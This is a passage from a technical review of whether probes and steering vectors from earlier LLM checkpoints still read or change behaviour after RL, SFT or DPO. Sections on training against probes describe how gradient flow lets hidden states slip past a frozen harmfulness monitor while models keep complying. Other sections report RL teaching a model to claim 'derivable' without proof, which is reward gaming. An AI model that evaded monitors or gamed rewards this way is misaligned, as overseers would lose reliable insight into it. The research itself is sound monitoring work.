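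A probe's AUROC can stay nearly constant while the probe becomes less useful in practice. A monitor that screens millions of requests has to run at a threshold with very few false alarms. For the high-stakes monitor, AUROC fell by a median of only 0.014, but the share of true cases it caught at a false-alarm rate of 1% fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

### Frozen and refitted probes during reinforcement learning

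Ravulapalli and Chadha compared the two kinds of probe as Olmo 3 7B was trained with RL to write code. The training used GRPO, which generates a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each test prompt pairs several names with tasks, adds distracting text, and then asks which task belongs to one of the names. The probe must use the hidden state at the end of the prompt to pick the right task out of 25 candidates.

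Over the course of RL, the accuracy of the probe frozen at the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the refitted probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.792. Ravulapalli and Chadha say that this comparison shows only that the fixed probe became less compatible with later checkpoints. They say it does not support attributing 0.072 of the fixed probe's drop to information loss and the remaining 0.078 to rotation.

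A refitted probe measures what a linear classifier can learn from a limited number of examples, so its accuracy would fall even if the hidden states kept the information but encoded it nonlinearly or in a way that took more examples to learn. Part of the gap between the old and refitted probes could also come from a shift in scores. Adding the same vector to every hidden state raises some of the 25 candidates' scores more than others' and can change which one scores highest. Refitting only the 25 offsets, while keeping the old directions, would show how much of the gap comes from such a shift.

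Refitted probes can also improve. In the older OLMo 2 7B, a refitted probe's accuracy on the same kind of task rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT. If a frozen probe's accuracy had stayed the same, its reading retention would still have fallen because the refitted probe improved.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports a much larger change of direction after GRPO. It compares Qwen3-0.6B with a publicly released version that someone else had trained with GRPO on mathematics problems, using probes that separate 200 mathematics problems from 200 factual questions of similar length. Averaged over the 28 layers, the cosine similarity between the directions before and after GRPO was 0.445 for the probes and 0.453 for the difference-of-means directions. But at the best layer, a refitted probe still had an AUROC of 1.00 and an accuracy of 0.995, compared with an accuracy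 of 0.9975 before GRPO.

This shows that the distinction remained but the best direction for reading it moved. It does not show that the old direction stopped working, because Nabi scored each direction only on its own checkpoint. When two classes are very far apart, many directions separate them. Under the cosine rule, if the native probe has a d′ of 6, a frozen probe at a cosine of 0.45 to it would have a d′ of 2.7 and an AUROC of 0.97. Even within the base model, the probe direction and the mean difference both separated the two groups almost perfectly, though their average cosine was only 0.85.

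How far hidden states move also seems to vary widely between RL runs. Nabi found an average cosine similarity of 0.49 between last-layer hidden states before and after GRPO. Tsatsos looked at RL-only descendants of the base models in that study and found similarities of at least 0.9998, which was too little change to test whether probes survive.

### A surviving probe in a model that stopped giving the right answer

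Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give the clearest example of a score shift. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles in which a goal either does or does not follow from given facts and rules. The model received a reward for answering "derivable" even without a valid proof. It received a reward for "underivable" only if it also listed everything that does follow and a program confirmed the list. When the reward for a correct list was too small given how often the model got the list right, RL trained the model to answer "derivable" almost regardless of the puzzle.

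Before RL, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe that separated derivable from underivable puzzles. They later applied it unchanged to ten models whose answers had collapsed in this way, and its AUROC was still 0.92–0.99. At its original threshold, though, it classified 55–98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, because their scores had risen past the threshold while mostly remaining below those of the derivable puzzles. In the models that were honest at the end of training, the probe was 91–99.6% accurate at the same threshold.

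Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the collapsed models still represent the truth. But the probe may instead track how strongly the model leans towards answering "derivable". RL could have strengthened that leaning for every puzzle but left it stronger for the derivable ones. Comparing the probe's scores with the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers would help decide between these explanations. Under either explanation, the frozen probe still ranks the puzzles correctly in models that hardly ever answer "underivable".

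### Training against the probe

All of these experiments used the probe only to measure the model. If a developer adds the probe's score to the training objective, gradient descent can lower the score directly without changing the behaviour. Moving the hidden state against the probe direction w always lowers the score, but to first order it changes the output only in proportion to g·w, which may be small.

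*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes fine-tuning two models that comply with harmful requests, a Mistral 7B and a Llama 3 8B with the refusal direction removed. The training penalized the hidden states of generated text whenever a harmfulness probe scored them too high. When the probe was frozen, the hidden states crossed its fixed boundary and the penalty fell to zero, but the models kept complying. Their responses still scored above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which measures harmfulness from 0 to 1.

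Updating the probe after every training step worked better. Harmfulness fell substantially, and probes fitted from scratch on the resulting models had AUROCs of 0.85–0.90, about the same as on the original models. But harmfulness fell partly because many responses, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text. In a separate experiment on dishonesty with Qwen3-14B, responses stayed coherent and the honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe. A new probe still detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98.

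In RL, a penalty on a probe's score can make low-scoring texts more likely, and it can also alter the hidden states so that the same text gets a lower score. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows that the original probe's reliability after training depends on whether the gradient flows through the score. When the researchers blocked that gradient, the penalty only pushed the model to write different texts, and the original probe stayed largely reliable. When they let the gradient through while training a model not to exploit flaws in its reward, the original probe became much less reliable, even in cases where the training suppressed the exploits. Refitting a linear probe restored monitoring, so the information was still present, but in a form the old probe could not read.

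When a probe stops reading a concept, the concept may have moved to another direction, been erased at that layer, or become nonlinearly encoded, a distinction drawn by Fel and colleagues. As a simple example of nonlinear encoding, let the concept be y = ±1 and let s be an independent random sign. If one coordinate holds s and another holds s·y, every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5, yet the product of the two coordinates is exactly y. In some of their image classifiers, a probe with quadratic terms recovered concepts that linear methods had removed.

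Fel and colleagues also found a safer way to use a fixed probe as a training signal. They had a frozen copy of the initial model read the text written by the model in training, then scored that text by applying a mean-difference direction to the copy's hidden states. The model in training can lower this score only by changing what it writes, not by rearranging its own hidden states. In their harmfulness experiments, this method produced less harmful models than the continuously updated probes they tested, at equal usefulness, and the concept remained easier to monitor.

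### What a surviving probe establishes

If a frozen probe keeps its AUROC, the information it reads is still linearly available along the old direction, at the old layer, for texts like those in the test. That information may not be the concept, however. In Nabi's experiment, a classifier that saw only word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.99, so a probe could do nearly as well by reading vocabulary. Tsatsos's probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15–0.20 on XSTest, but by as little as 0.03 on the second set of prompts. A probe that relies on wording may keep its AUROC only because the later checkpoint still represents the words.

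A probe that still works also does not show that the model uses the information. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a minimal counterexample. Suppose the correct answer is 0 or 1, and the model's final scores for these answers are 0 and (correct answer − 2). The score for answer 1 is then −2 or −1, which reveals the correct answer, but the model always answers 0 because both values are below 0. Testing whether an output depends on a direction requires changing the hidden state along that direction and checking whether the output changes.

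## When a steering vector from an earlier checkpoint still changes behaviour

An old steering vector can have no effect on a later checkpoint for reasons other than the further training. The experimenter may have applied it too weakly, or at a layer or token where it would not have worked before that training either.

### Strength, layer and token position

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, show why experimenters scale a steering vector to the length of the hidden state. They measured average hidden-state lengths of 103.7 in a Qwen model and 26.7 in a Llama model. The steering strengths they used on the Qwen model, 20 to 50, were 75–190% of the Llama model's average length and badly damaged its text when applied there.

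Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, adjust the strength at every token. For a direction u of length 1, they use

a = m − h·u

where m is the average projection on u for prompts that contain the instruction they want the model to follow. After the push, the projection equals m exactly, so a state that already lies far along u receives only a small push. But if m comes from an earlier checkpoint, it can go stale in the same way as a probe's threshold. If training has raised every projection by 2, the push will be 2 too small.

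The choice of layers matters just as much. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) added a happiness vector to CrystalChat, a chat model with about 7 billion parameters, as it replied to an insult. At strength 40 in the last seven layers, the reply stayed polite and neutral. The same strength in the last 11 layers produced a delighted reply, as if the user had complimented it. With 15 layers and a strength of 60, the text broke down into repetitions of "share" and "happy".

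A vector found at one layer may not work at another. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a separate steering vector for each layer of two models to improve their mathematics. As the effect of an early vector passed through the network, it soon became nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained for later layers. In Gupta and Gupta's Llama model, subtracting a direction at layer 15 lowered the behaviour by 20 percentage points more than a random push did, but at layer 21 the difference was only 2 points. Anyone who tested only layer 21 could have concluded that the model no longer responded to the direction.

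Some vectors act mostly at one token. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Sinii and colleagues' vector for the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the original model and a fully trained one. It worked largely by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Appending "To" to the prompt gave about 75% of the same gain. Steering only the later tokens would presumably have had little effect.

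### Adding, subtracting and ablating

Besides addition and ablation, experimenters use subtraction and amplification. The table compares the four and gives the first-order change in output for each. Here g is again the gradient of the output, and v has length 1.

| Operation | New hidden state | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | h + a·v | a(g·v) |
| Subtraction | h − a·v | −a(g·v) |
| Ablation | h − (h·v)v | −(h·v)(g·v) |
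| Amplification | h + a(h·v)v | a(h·v)(g·v) |

Adding or subtracting v tests only whether the later layers respond to v. Amplification and ablation also need the hidden state to have a component along v. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) points out that amplification therefore cannot induce a concept that is absent.

Subtraction and ablation are easy to confuse because both can suppress a behaviour. Suppose a hidden state has a component of 3 along the unit vector v. Ablation reduces it to 0, but subtracting 50·v takes it to −47, a value that ordinary text may never produce. If the behaviour disappears at −47, the later layers respond to v, but the behaviour may not have depended on the original component of 3.

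The sign of a steering vector's effect also needs testing. Stolfo and colleagues computed vectors from prompts with and without an instruction to avoid a certain word. Adding such a vector made the word more likely, perhaps because the instruction itself mentions it. To keep the word out, they had to subtract a vector computed from instructions to include it.

### When a model becomes steerable

A vector moved from another checkpoint can only be judged against a native one, computed on the checkpoint being steered, so it matters whether native vectors work early in training. She and colleagues tested this on Crystal, the base model of CrystalChat. They took a checkpoint every 15,000 steps, briefly fine-tuned each on dialogue so that it could answer prompts, and computed new vectors for six emotions. Each vector was the first principal component, or direction of greatest variance, of the differences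 between hidden states for paired scenarios. ChatGPT then rated how strongly the steered responses expressed the emotion.

Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when it became effective quite suddenly, although the model could already express anger by then. Steering towards fear also began to work relatively early, while steering towards sadness, surprise and disgust took longer to work and never worked as well. In a separate multiple-choice test, vectors for correct answers lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at late ones.

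The 68% point in training applies to the vector and the network together. Early in training, the first principal component explained barely more variance than the next few, and before 48% the anger vectors looked like noise when She and colleagues compared them with hidden states. A noisy vector would fail even in a network that responded to the right one. Adding the final checkpoint's anger vector to the earlier checkpoints would help show whether the earlier failures came from the vector or the network.

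By contrast, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors for character traits steered Apertus 8B, another open model, from early in its pretraining. Vectors from its first trillion tokens also steered the post-trained version, though those from later checkpoints did so more strongly. The exception was the vector for evil, which had almost no effect on the post-trained model if it came from a checkpoint before 13 trillion tokens. The two studies differ in model, concept and method of finding the vector, so it is hard to say which of these differences explains why steering started to work at different points in training.

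### A poor target can look like failed steering

Ravulapalli and Chadha partly separated two reasons steering can fail: the push is poorly chosen, or the network doesn't respond to pushes. They used the name-and-task prompts described earlier, with six pairs in each, and tried to correct the wrong answers of two Pythia models. At each checkpoint, they trained a probe to pick the right task. They then pushed the hidden state away from the model's answer and towards another answer, using a direction built from the probe's weights for the two. Every push was half as long as the hidden state.

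One version pushed toward the answer the probe had picked, the oracle version pushed toward the correct answer, and a third pushed in a random direction. The table shows how many wrong answers each version corrected.

| Model | Step | Wrong answers | Probe's answer as target | Correct answer as target | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| | 8,000 | 298 | 56 | 239 | 12 |
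| | 143,000 | 271 | 174 | 241 | 21 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 18 | 29 | 5 |
| | 8,000 | 214 | 35 | 98 | 7 |
| | 143,000 | 182 | 100 | 159 | 15 |

At step 8,000 of the smaller model's training, the probe-guided push repaired only 19% of the errors, while the oracle push repaired 80%. So the later layers did respond to pushes, but many of the probe-guided ones had the wrong target.

The two pushes are identical whenever the probe picks the correct answer, so any difference in repairs must come from cases where it picks a wrong one. At step 8,000, the difference is 183 repairs out of 298 errors, so the probe picked a wrong target for at least 61% of them.

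By the end of training, the probe-guided rate had risen by 45 percentage points and the oracle rate by only 9. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that these totals don't show whether better targets produced most of the improvement, and they also chose a different layer at each checkpoint. In the larger model, the oracle rate rose from 46% to 87% over the same period, so better targets are unlikely to explain all of that model's improvement.

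At step 1,000 of the smaller model's training, even the oracle push repaired only 3% of the errors. This looks more like an unresponsive network, but it is not conclusive, because the oracle supplies only the correct answer. The direction towards that answer still comes from the probe's weights, so a poor probe gives a poor direction.

Counting only the repaired answers also overstates the benefit of steering. On all 400 prompts at step 8,000, probe-guided steering lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 0.255 to 0.238. It repaired 56 wrong answers, so it must have spoiled about 63 of the 102 correct ones. At the final checkpoint, steering raised accuracy from 0.323 to 0.753 and spoiled only about two correct answers.

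### An unembedding that lags behind

A network early in training may also respond poorly to steering because its unembedding is not yet well trained. The unembedding is the last step, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the final hidden state. For a choice between "are" and "is", the gradient g with respect to that state is the row for "are" minus the row for "is". A steering vector added there favours "are" only to the extent that it points along this difference.

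*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen et al., 2026) tracked the unembedding through the training of three Pythia models. The unembedding reorganized most between steps 512 and 1,600, which is 0.4–1.1% of the way through training. At step 512 of Pythia 6.9B, a linear probe on the final hidden state could tell almost perfectly whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model still did no better than chance at choosing the matching verb form.

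To separate the effects of the hidden states and the unembedding, He and colleagues kept the hidden states fixed and swapped in the unembedding from another checkpoint. At step 512, none of the intermediate unembeddings they tried produced the correct verb form more often than chance. A probe could therefore read the subject's number, but along a direction that none of these unembeddings used to select the verb form. Swapping did help predict ordinary text. In Pythia 1B, the unembedding from step 1,000 lowered the prediction loss for hidden states from step 256 by 1.50 nats, a large improvement.

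They also trained small models that differed only in the unembedding's learning rate. By step 1,024, the model's output had caught up with what a probe could read at both the normal rate and four times that rate. At a quarter of the normal rate, this took until step 2,048. The final losses were nearly the same. The unembedding's learning rate therefore affects the delay, although changing it also changes what the hidden states learn.

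He et al. did not test steering vectors, so any link to steering is an inference. Still, Ravulapalli and Chadha's oracle pushes failed in Pythia 1.4B at step 1,000, which falls within the period of reorganization. An immature unembedding is unlikely to explain why anger became steerable only 68% of the way through Crystal's training, unless Crystal's unembedding matured far later than those of the Pythia models.

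### Moving vectors between base and post-trained models

Sinii and colleagues also moved vectors between related models after pretraining, this time using one vector for every layer. The vectors started at zero, and RL adjusted them to produce more correct answers to mathematics problems while the model's weights stayed fixed. The table gives writing retention, where the effect is the gain in mathematics scores.

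| From → to | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base → Instruct | 94% | 55% | 74% |
| Instruct → Base | 38% | 36% | 28% |
| Base → Math | 36% | 32% | – |
| Math → Base | 32% | 74% | – |
| Instruct → Math | 21% | 5% | – |
| Math → Instruct | 31% | −34% | – |

In all three families, vectors from the base model worked better in the Instruct model than the Instruct model's vectors worked in the base model. So a later checkpoint can respond well to an old vector even when its own vectors barely improve the earlier one. Some of the asymmetry may arise because each percentage is relative to a different model's native gain. The negative entry means the vectors from the mathematics model made the 7B Instruct model worse.

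The high figures are weak evidence that a reasoning mechanism survived instruction tuning. The vectors are trained for their effect on the answer, and part of that effect may be just a preference for opening with "To". They also have no obvious counterpart for reading, so the experiment tests only steering.

Stolfo and colleagues moved vectors from instruction-tuned models to their base models. Sinii and colleagues had found low retention for transfers from tuned to base models. Stolfo and colleagues' vectors were mean differences between prompts with and without a formatting instruction, such as a request for JSON or lowercase text. In both the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, the tuned model's vectors made the base model follow the formats more often. A vector for brevity also shortened the larger base model's answers, and higher strengths shortened them more.

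In the 2-billion-parameter model, the moved vectors worked better than native ones, so writing retention exceeded 100%. This is plausibly because instruction tuning gives a cleaner estimate of a direction to which the base model already responds. A weak native result therefore does not mean that the base model lacks the mechanisms to follow the format.

### How much of DPO's effect can steering reproduce?

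Gupta and Gupta used steering to test whether post-training strengthens a direction that the model already has. They studied questions where the prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in training. Before any further training, they took the mean difference between Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's hidden states when it answered from the prompt and its hidden states when it answered from memory.

Adding this direction to the same model at strength 30 raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 0.467 to 0.584, while random directions had no such effect. DPO training raised the share to 0.759, so steering recovered 40% of DPO's gain (0.117 of 0.292). At this strength, however, the side effect on the model's next-token predictions exceeded Gupta and Gupta's limit. The largest strength they tested that stayed within all their limits recovered 35%.

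The 40% is not a retention figure, because it comes from steering the checkpoint in which they found the direction. It shows that a direction available before DPO can produce part of what DPO achieves. To see whether the trained models still responded to it, they subtracted the old direction at strength 50:

| Model | Answers following the prompt, random push | Old direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|
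| After DPO | 0.701 | 0.425 |
| After SFT on conflicting facts | 0.672 | 0.267 |

The old direction clearly still changes behaviour in both models. Gupta and Gupta conclude that the gains largely depend on mechanisms that existed before training. Subtracting the direction is weaker evidence for that than directional ablation would be. The subtraction also lowered both rates below the 0.460 that the starting model reached with a random steering vector, so it seems to have done more than cancel the gain.

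Gupta and Gupta also have evidence that does not rely on subtraction. Attention heads are the components of a transformer that move information between tokens. They disabled each head in turn and listed the eight that mattered most for following the prompt. For each trained model they examined, seven or eight of these heads were also on the starting model's list, whereas none were on the list for a task that tested memory. This makes it quite plausible that the trained models reuse the starting model's mechanism, although it doesn't rule out that training added something elsewhere.

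### Fine-tuning around an edit in the weights

Glass and colleagues approached persistence from the other side. They built a steering edit into a model's weights, trained the model further, and checked whether the edit and its effect survived. One of their edits amplified a direction for brevity. For every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, they used

W′ = W + a·v(vᵀW)

The component of the output along v is 1 + a times as large with W′ as with W. They chose a separately for each layer, to shorten answers with little side effect. They then trained the edited model further, using either SFT on a general question-and-answer dataset or RL with a reward model. The table gives the average answer length in tokens when the prompt asked for a brief summary.

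| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then SFT | Edited, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

RL left the effect in place in all five models. After SFT, the three Llama models still gave short answers, but Qwen3 lost most of the effect (only about ten tokens of difference remained) and SOLAR's answers returned to their original length. These losses occurred even though SFT reversed at most 0.1% of the amplification along v in the brevity runs.

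The effect of the matrix W′ can change even if W′ itself stays intact, because the component it writes along v is vᵀW′z, where z is the layer's internal activity, and training can change z. Training can also change how later layers respond to that component, or lengthen answers by a route unrelated to v. Only a change in the later layers' response would mean that the direction itself no longer steers behaviour.

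Glass and colleagues favour the view that the models develop other pathways around the edit. They expect that steering along the old direction would no longer work, but they did not steer the fine-tuned models again to check. For brevity, they also compared edited and unedited models only after RL, when answers averaged 59.4 tokens with the edit and 95.9 without it. If SFT would have lengthened the unedited SOLAR's answers well beyond 128 tokens, the edit might still be shortening them as much as before. Adding the old brevity vector to the fine-tuned SOLAR and comparing its effect with a native vector's would show whether the later layers still respond to it.

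## Studies that test both uses on the same checkpoints

Placing a direction in the table of four outcomes requires moving it to a later checkpoint, testing it there as both a probe and a steering vector, and comparing each result with the native direction's. Most experiments cover only one use. For example, Tsatsos and Duan moved probes, and Sinii and colleagues moved steering vectors. Three studies examine both uses within one lineage, but only one of their results, on truthfulness, includes both comparisons for the same moved direction.

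### Truthfulness: both uses survive

Du and colleagues took a truthfulness direction from layer 12 of the base model Llama 3.1 8B and applied it to an SFT model and to Meta's Instruct model. They computed the direction from statements on five topics, such as the symbols of chemical elements, and tested it on a sixth, rotating through all six. They tested whether it could separate true from false statements as a probe and flip the model's answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE" as a steering vector.

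They expressed the steering effect as a share of the largest possible change. Suppose that for false statements the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" averages −0.8. A push can raise this difference by at most 1.8, to 1. If the push raises the difference to 0.82, the effect is 1.62 / 1.8, or 0.90. The table gives averages over the six topics and includes a second model family, Mistral 7B.

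| Later checkpoint | Probe accuracy: native | Probe accuracy: base model's | Steering effect: native | Steering effect: base model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama SFT | 90.6% | 91.3% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Llama Instruct | 92.7% | 93.2% | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Mistral Instruct | 87.2% | 89.0% | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Results for the individual topics are much the same. With 50% accuracy as the chance level, reading retention ranges from 95% to 114% and writing retention from 96% to 106%. The largest loss for a moved probe was on statements about animal classes in the Llama Instruct model, where its accuracy was 96.5% and the native probe's was 98.8%. The loss is larger when measured by d′, which would be 3.6 for the moved probe and 4.5 for the native one, a retention of 81%, if the scores were normally distributed and the thresholds ideal.

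This is good evidence that both uses still worked. However, the steering test only involved adding and subtracting the direction, so it doesn't show that the model's own answers depend on it. A vector that just made one of the two answer words more likely would also pass the test.

### Refusal: steering mostly fails, and nobody tested reading

Du and colleagues moved refusal directions in the same way, from base models to their post-trained versions. They computed each direction as the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts. To steer, they added the direction on harmless prompts and ablated it on harmful ones. The table gives the share of 100 responses that opened with a phrase such as "I can't", before and after steering.

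| Later checkpoint | Native added | Base model's added | Retention | Native ablated | Base model's ablated | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | 0.01 → 1.00 | 0.01 → 0.85 | 85% | 0.99 → 0.79 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.00 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.08 | 8% | 0.98 → 0.01 | 0.98 → 0.95 | 3% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.03 → 0.27 | 37% | 0.85 → 0.04 | 0.85 → 0.13 | 89% |
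| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.02 → 0.75 | 0.02 → 0.09 | 10% | 0.98 → 0.00 | 0.98 → 0.87 | 11% |

In the Llama and Gemma Instruct models, the base model's direction clearly no longer steers, since neither adding nor ablating it works, while both work with the native direction. Results for the other two models are mixed. The ablation result for the Llama SFT model is weak evidence because ablating even the native direction had only a small effect. In Qwen, ablating the base model's direction worked nearly as well as ablating the native one, but adding it did not.

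The Qwen result may be partly due to vector length, because Du and colleagues added each vector at its original length. If a base model separates harmful from harmless prompts less widely than its chat version does, its mean-difference vector is shorter, and adding it changes the activations less. Length doesn't affect ablation, which scales the direction to length 1. Repeating the addition with vectors of equal length would test this explanation. Vector length cannot explain the results for the Llama and Gemma Instruct models, in which ablation failed too.

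For Llama, Du and colleagues chose the most effective token position for each checkpoint, which was the fourth-last token in the base model, the second-last in the SFT model and the last in the Instruct model, so the comparison changes the token as well as the checkpoint. But they used the last token throughout for Gemma, and the old direction failed there as well. The Llama SFT model also comes from Tülu 3, a separate open post-training project, and is not a stage in the making of Meta's Instruct model. Du and colleagues suggest that DPO might explain why the two models respond so differently to the base model's direction, but these checkpoints can't isolate its effect.

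They also applied the SFT model's refusal direction to the Instruct model. Adding it raised refusals of harmless prompts to 0.98, and ablating it lowered refusals of harmful prompts from 0.98 to 0.36, for retentions of 98% and 64%. The two models share only the base model, yet the SFT model's direction transfers to the Instruct model far better than the base model's does. So post-training probably didn't just rotate the refusal direction arbitrarily, because two separate runs would then be unlikely to agree. It may have strengthened a direction that the base model used only weakly. The base model's direction may also be a poor estimate, since that model refused only 21% of the harmful prompts to begin with.

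It is not yet known whether these refusal results belong under "only reading survives" or "neither survives", because Du and colleagues report no refusal probe, moved or native, in the main text or appendix. The low cosine similarity between the base and post-trained directions doesn't show that reading failed, since an old probe can still work well after a large rotation. Tsatsos found that probes for harmful requests kept most of their separation when moved from base to post-trained models, so reading may well have survived here too. One could test this by projecting the Instruct model's hidden states for both kinds of prompt onto the base model's direction and computing the AUROC. Both kinds of prompt should contain the same alarming words, as in XSTest, because otherwise a probe could succeed from vocabulary alone.

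### Authorship: old probes work, but the answers get worse

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The models had to judge whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

The study computes d′ for both the probes and the models' own answers. An answer's score is the log-odds of the word for "AI" over the word for "human". As with a probe, a constant lean towards one answer doesn't affect d′. A negative d′ means the model leans more towards "AI" for the human texts than for the AI texts.

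Native probes at the position where the model produces its answer did well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. The d′ of the answers themselves was often close to 0 or negative, and post-training lowered it by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). It fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and corpus. With two other versions of the prompt included, the average drop was 0.29, but d′ fell with all three versions in only eight of the 18 combinations.

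To check whether the hidden states had changed, Laubrock trained a probe on each checkpoint and tested it on the other. At the text's tokens, these transferred probes lost no more than 0.15 d′ on average at any depth. But many of them had the highest d′ measurable with so few texts, where a loss is hard to detect. The chats are a better test because probes there had a d′ of only 1.30–2.48 on the checkpoint they were trained on. The largest loss for any model in the chats was 0.16 d′, so reading retention was at least 88%.

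At the answer position, the losses were much larger and grew with depth. In the upper third of the network, moved probes lost between 0.7 and 1.9 d′ on average, depending on the corpus. In four of the six families, native probes at this position also got worse on at least one corpus.

Two details limit what the moved probes show. First, Laubrock standardized the hidden states of each checkpoint separately, which corrects for changes in the average and spread of each coordinate, so a completely frozen probe might do worse. Second, a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chats, higher than the median probe, so the probes that still work may be detecting ordinary vocabulary and style.

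### What the authorship study's steering tests measured

The drop in the answers' d′ shows that the model's unsteered answers follow authorship less closely. A steering vector from the base model might still change those answers, so the drop does not measure how much of the vector's steering effect survives further training. Laubrock also ran steering tests, but with each checkpoint's own direction, so the effect of steering with a direction from another checkpoint remains unmeasured.

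Laubrock added the difference between the class means at the answer position and compared its effect with that of 100 control directions. For authorship, this push had a larger effect than the controls in six of 17 combinations of model, corpus and layer. In all six, pushing towards "AI" made the answer "human" more likely, even though a probe could use the same class difference to identify AI texts. In the post-trained Gemma 3 12B, a push of two standard deviations changed the log-odds of the chat answers by 7.38 in the wrong direction.

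Laubrock doesn't count this as independent evidence of a reversed readout, because the difference between the class means at the answer position already contains much of the model's decision. If the answer depends roughly linearly on this hidden state, a push along that difference will reproduce any error the answers already show. Across all 25 combinations, which include two other judgments, the predicted effect of moving by one class difference correlated at 0.91 with the observed difference in the answers. A push at the text tokens or at earlier layers would be a stronger test.

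### Stitching: which layers carry the change?

For two of the models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, the answers to the textbook summaries had already become worse after SFT. Laubrock located the change by joining the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of the other, as follows:

1. Run the prompt through the first k layers of one checkpoint.
2. Pass the hidden states at every token, unchanged, to layer k + 1 of the other checkpoint.
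3. Let that checkpoint's remaining layers produce the answer, and compute d′ over all texts.
4. Repeat with different values of k and with the two checkpoints swapped.

Both models have 32 layers. The results for the textbook summaries were nearly the opposite of what we would expect if only the last layers had changed. In that case, the hybrid would behave like the checkpoint that supplied its upper layers.

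| Lower layers | Upper layers | Apertus: d′ of answers | OLMo 2: d′ of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| SFT | SFT | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base (first 8 in Apertus, 16 in OLMo 2) | SFT | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| SFT (first 8 in Apertus, 6 in OLMo 2) | Base | −0.50 | −0.48 |

The weights responsible for the change are therefore in the lower half of the network. But the Apertus hybrids fell outside their parents' range, which suggests that joining two checkpoints itself has effects. Laubrock ran a control on true and false statements about various facts, which SFT had hardly affected, and those hybrids stayed within 0.08 of their parents' range. But the models were far from chance on these statements, and answers near chance may be easier to disturb. On the chats, the early base layers largely removed the effect of SFT, but the first eight SFT layers did not reproduce it in either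 model.

### Patching: which tokens carry the change?

Activation patching replaces hidden states at chosen tokens only. Laubrock ran one checkpoint on a prompt and stored its hidden states after a given layer, then ran the other checkpoint on the same prompt, replacing its hidden states at some tokens with the stored ones. If the second checkpoint's answers become like the first's, the states at those tokens carry the difference. Replacing the states at every token is the same operation as stitching at that layer.

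Swapping the two models' states for the text itself at layer 16 had almost no effect. The Apertus base model had a d′ of 0.43 with either its own text states or the SFT model's. Swapping the states at the tokens after the text, which contain the question and the cue to answer, transferred the whole difference between the models. The base model fell to −0.42 with the SFT model's states, and the SFT model rose from −0.04 to 0.41 with the base model's.

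This fits the stitching results because early layers process every token, including those of the question. SFT can change how early layers carry information from the text to the question tokens, while leaving the text's own hidden states nearly the same. A probe on the text tokens would then keep working even though the model's answers had changed. The information a probe reads and the computation that uses it can therefore be at different tokens as well as in different layers.

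By layer 16, though, the question tokens have already taken in information from the text at all the lower layers, so swapping the text states there cannot reveal an earlier contribution. When Laubrock repeated the test at 12 layers, the text states carried about a quarter to two thirds of the difference in parts of the lower half of Apertus, but none at any layer of OLMo 2. From layer 14 on, only the tokens after the text mattered in either model.

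Du and colleagues also patched hidden states between checkpoints, one token and layer at a time. They took a hidden state from a base model as it processed a true statement and inserted it into a post-trained model that was processing a matching false one. This almost always pushed the answer towards "TRUE". Patching from the post-trained model into the base model often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and adds new ones that the base model can't use. This is similar to Sinii and colleagues' finding that steering vectors transferred better from base to Instruct models than the other way. The patching result is weaker evidence about any one direction, because a complete hidden state contains every direction.

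### Negated statements: post-training repairs the answers

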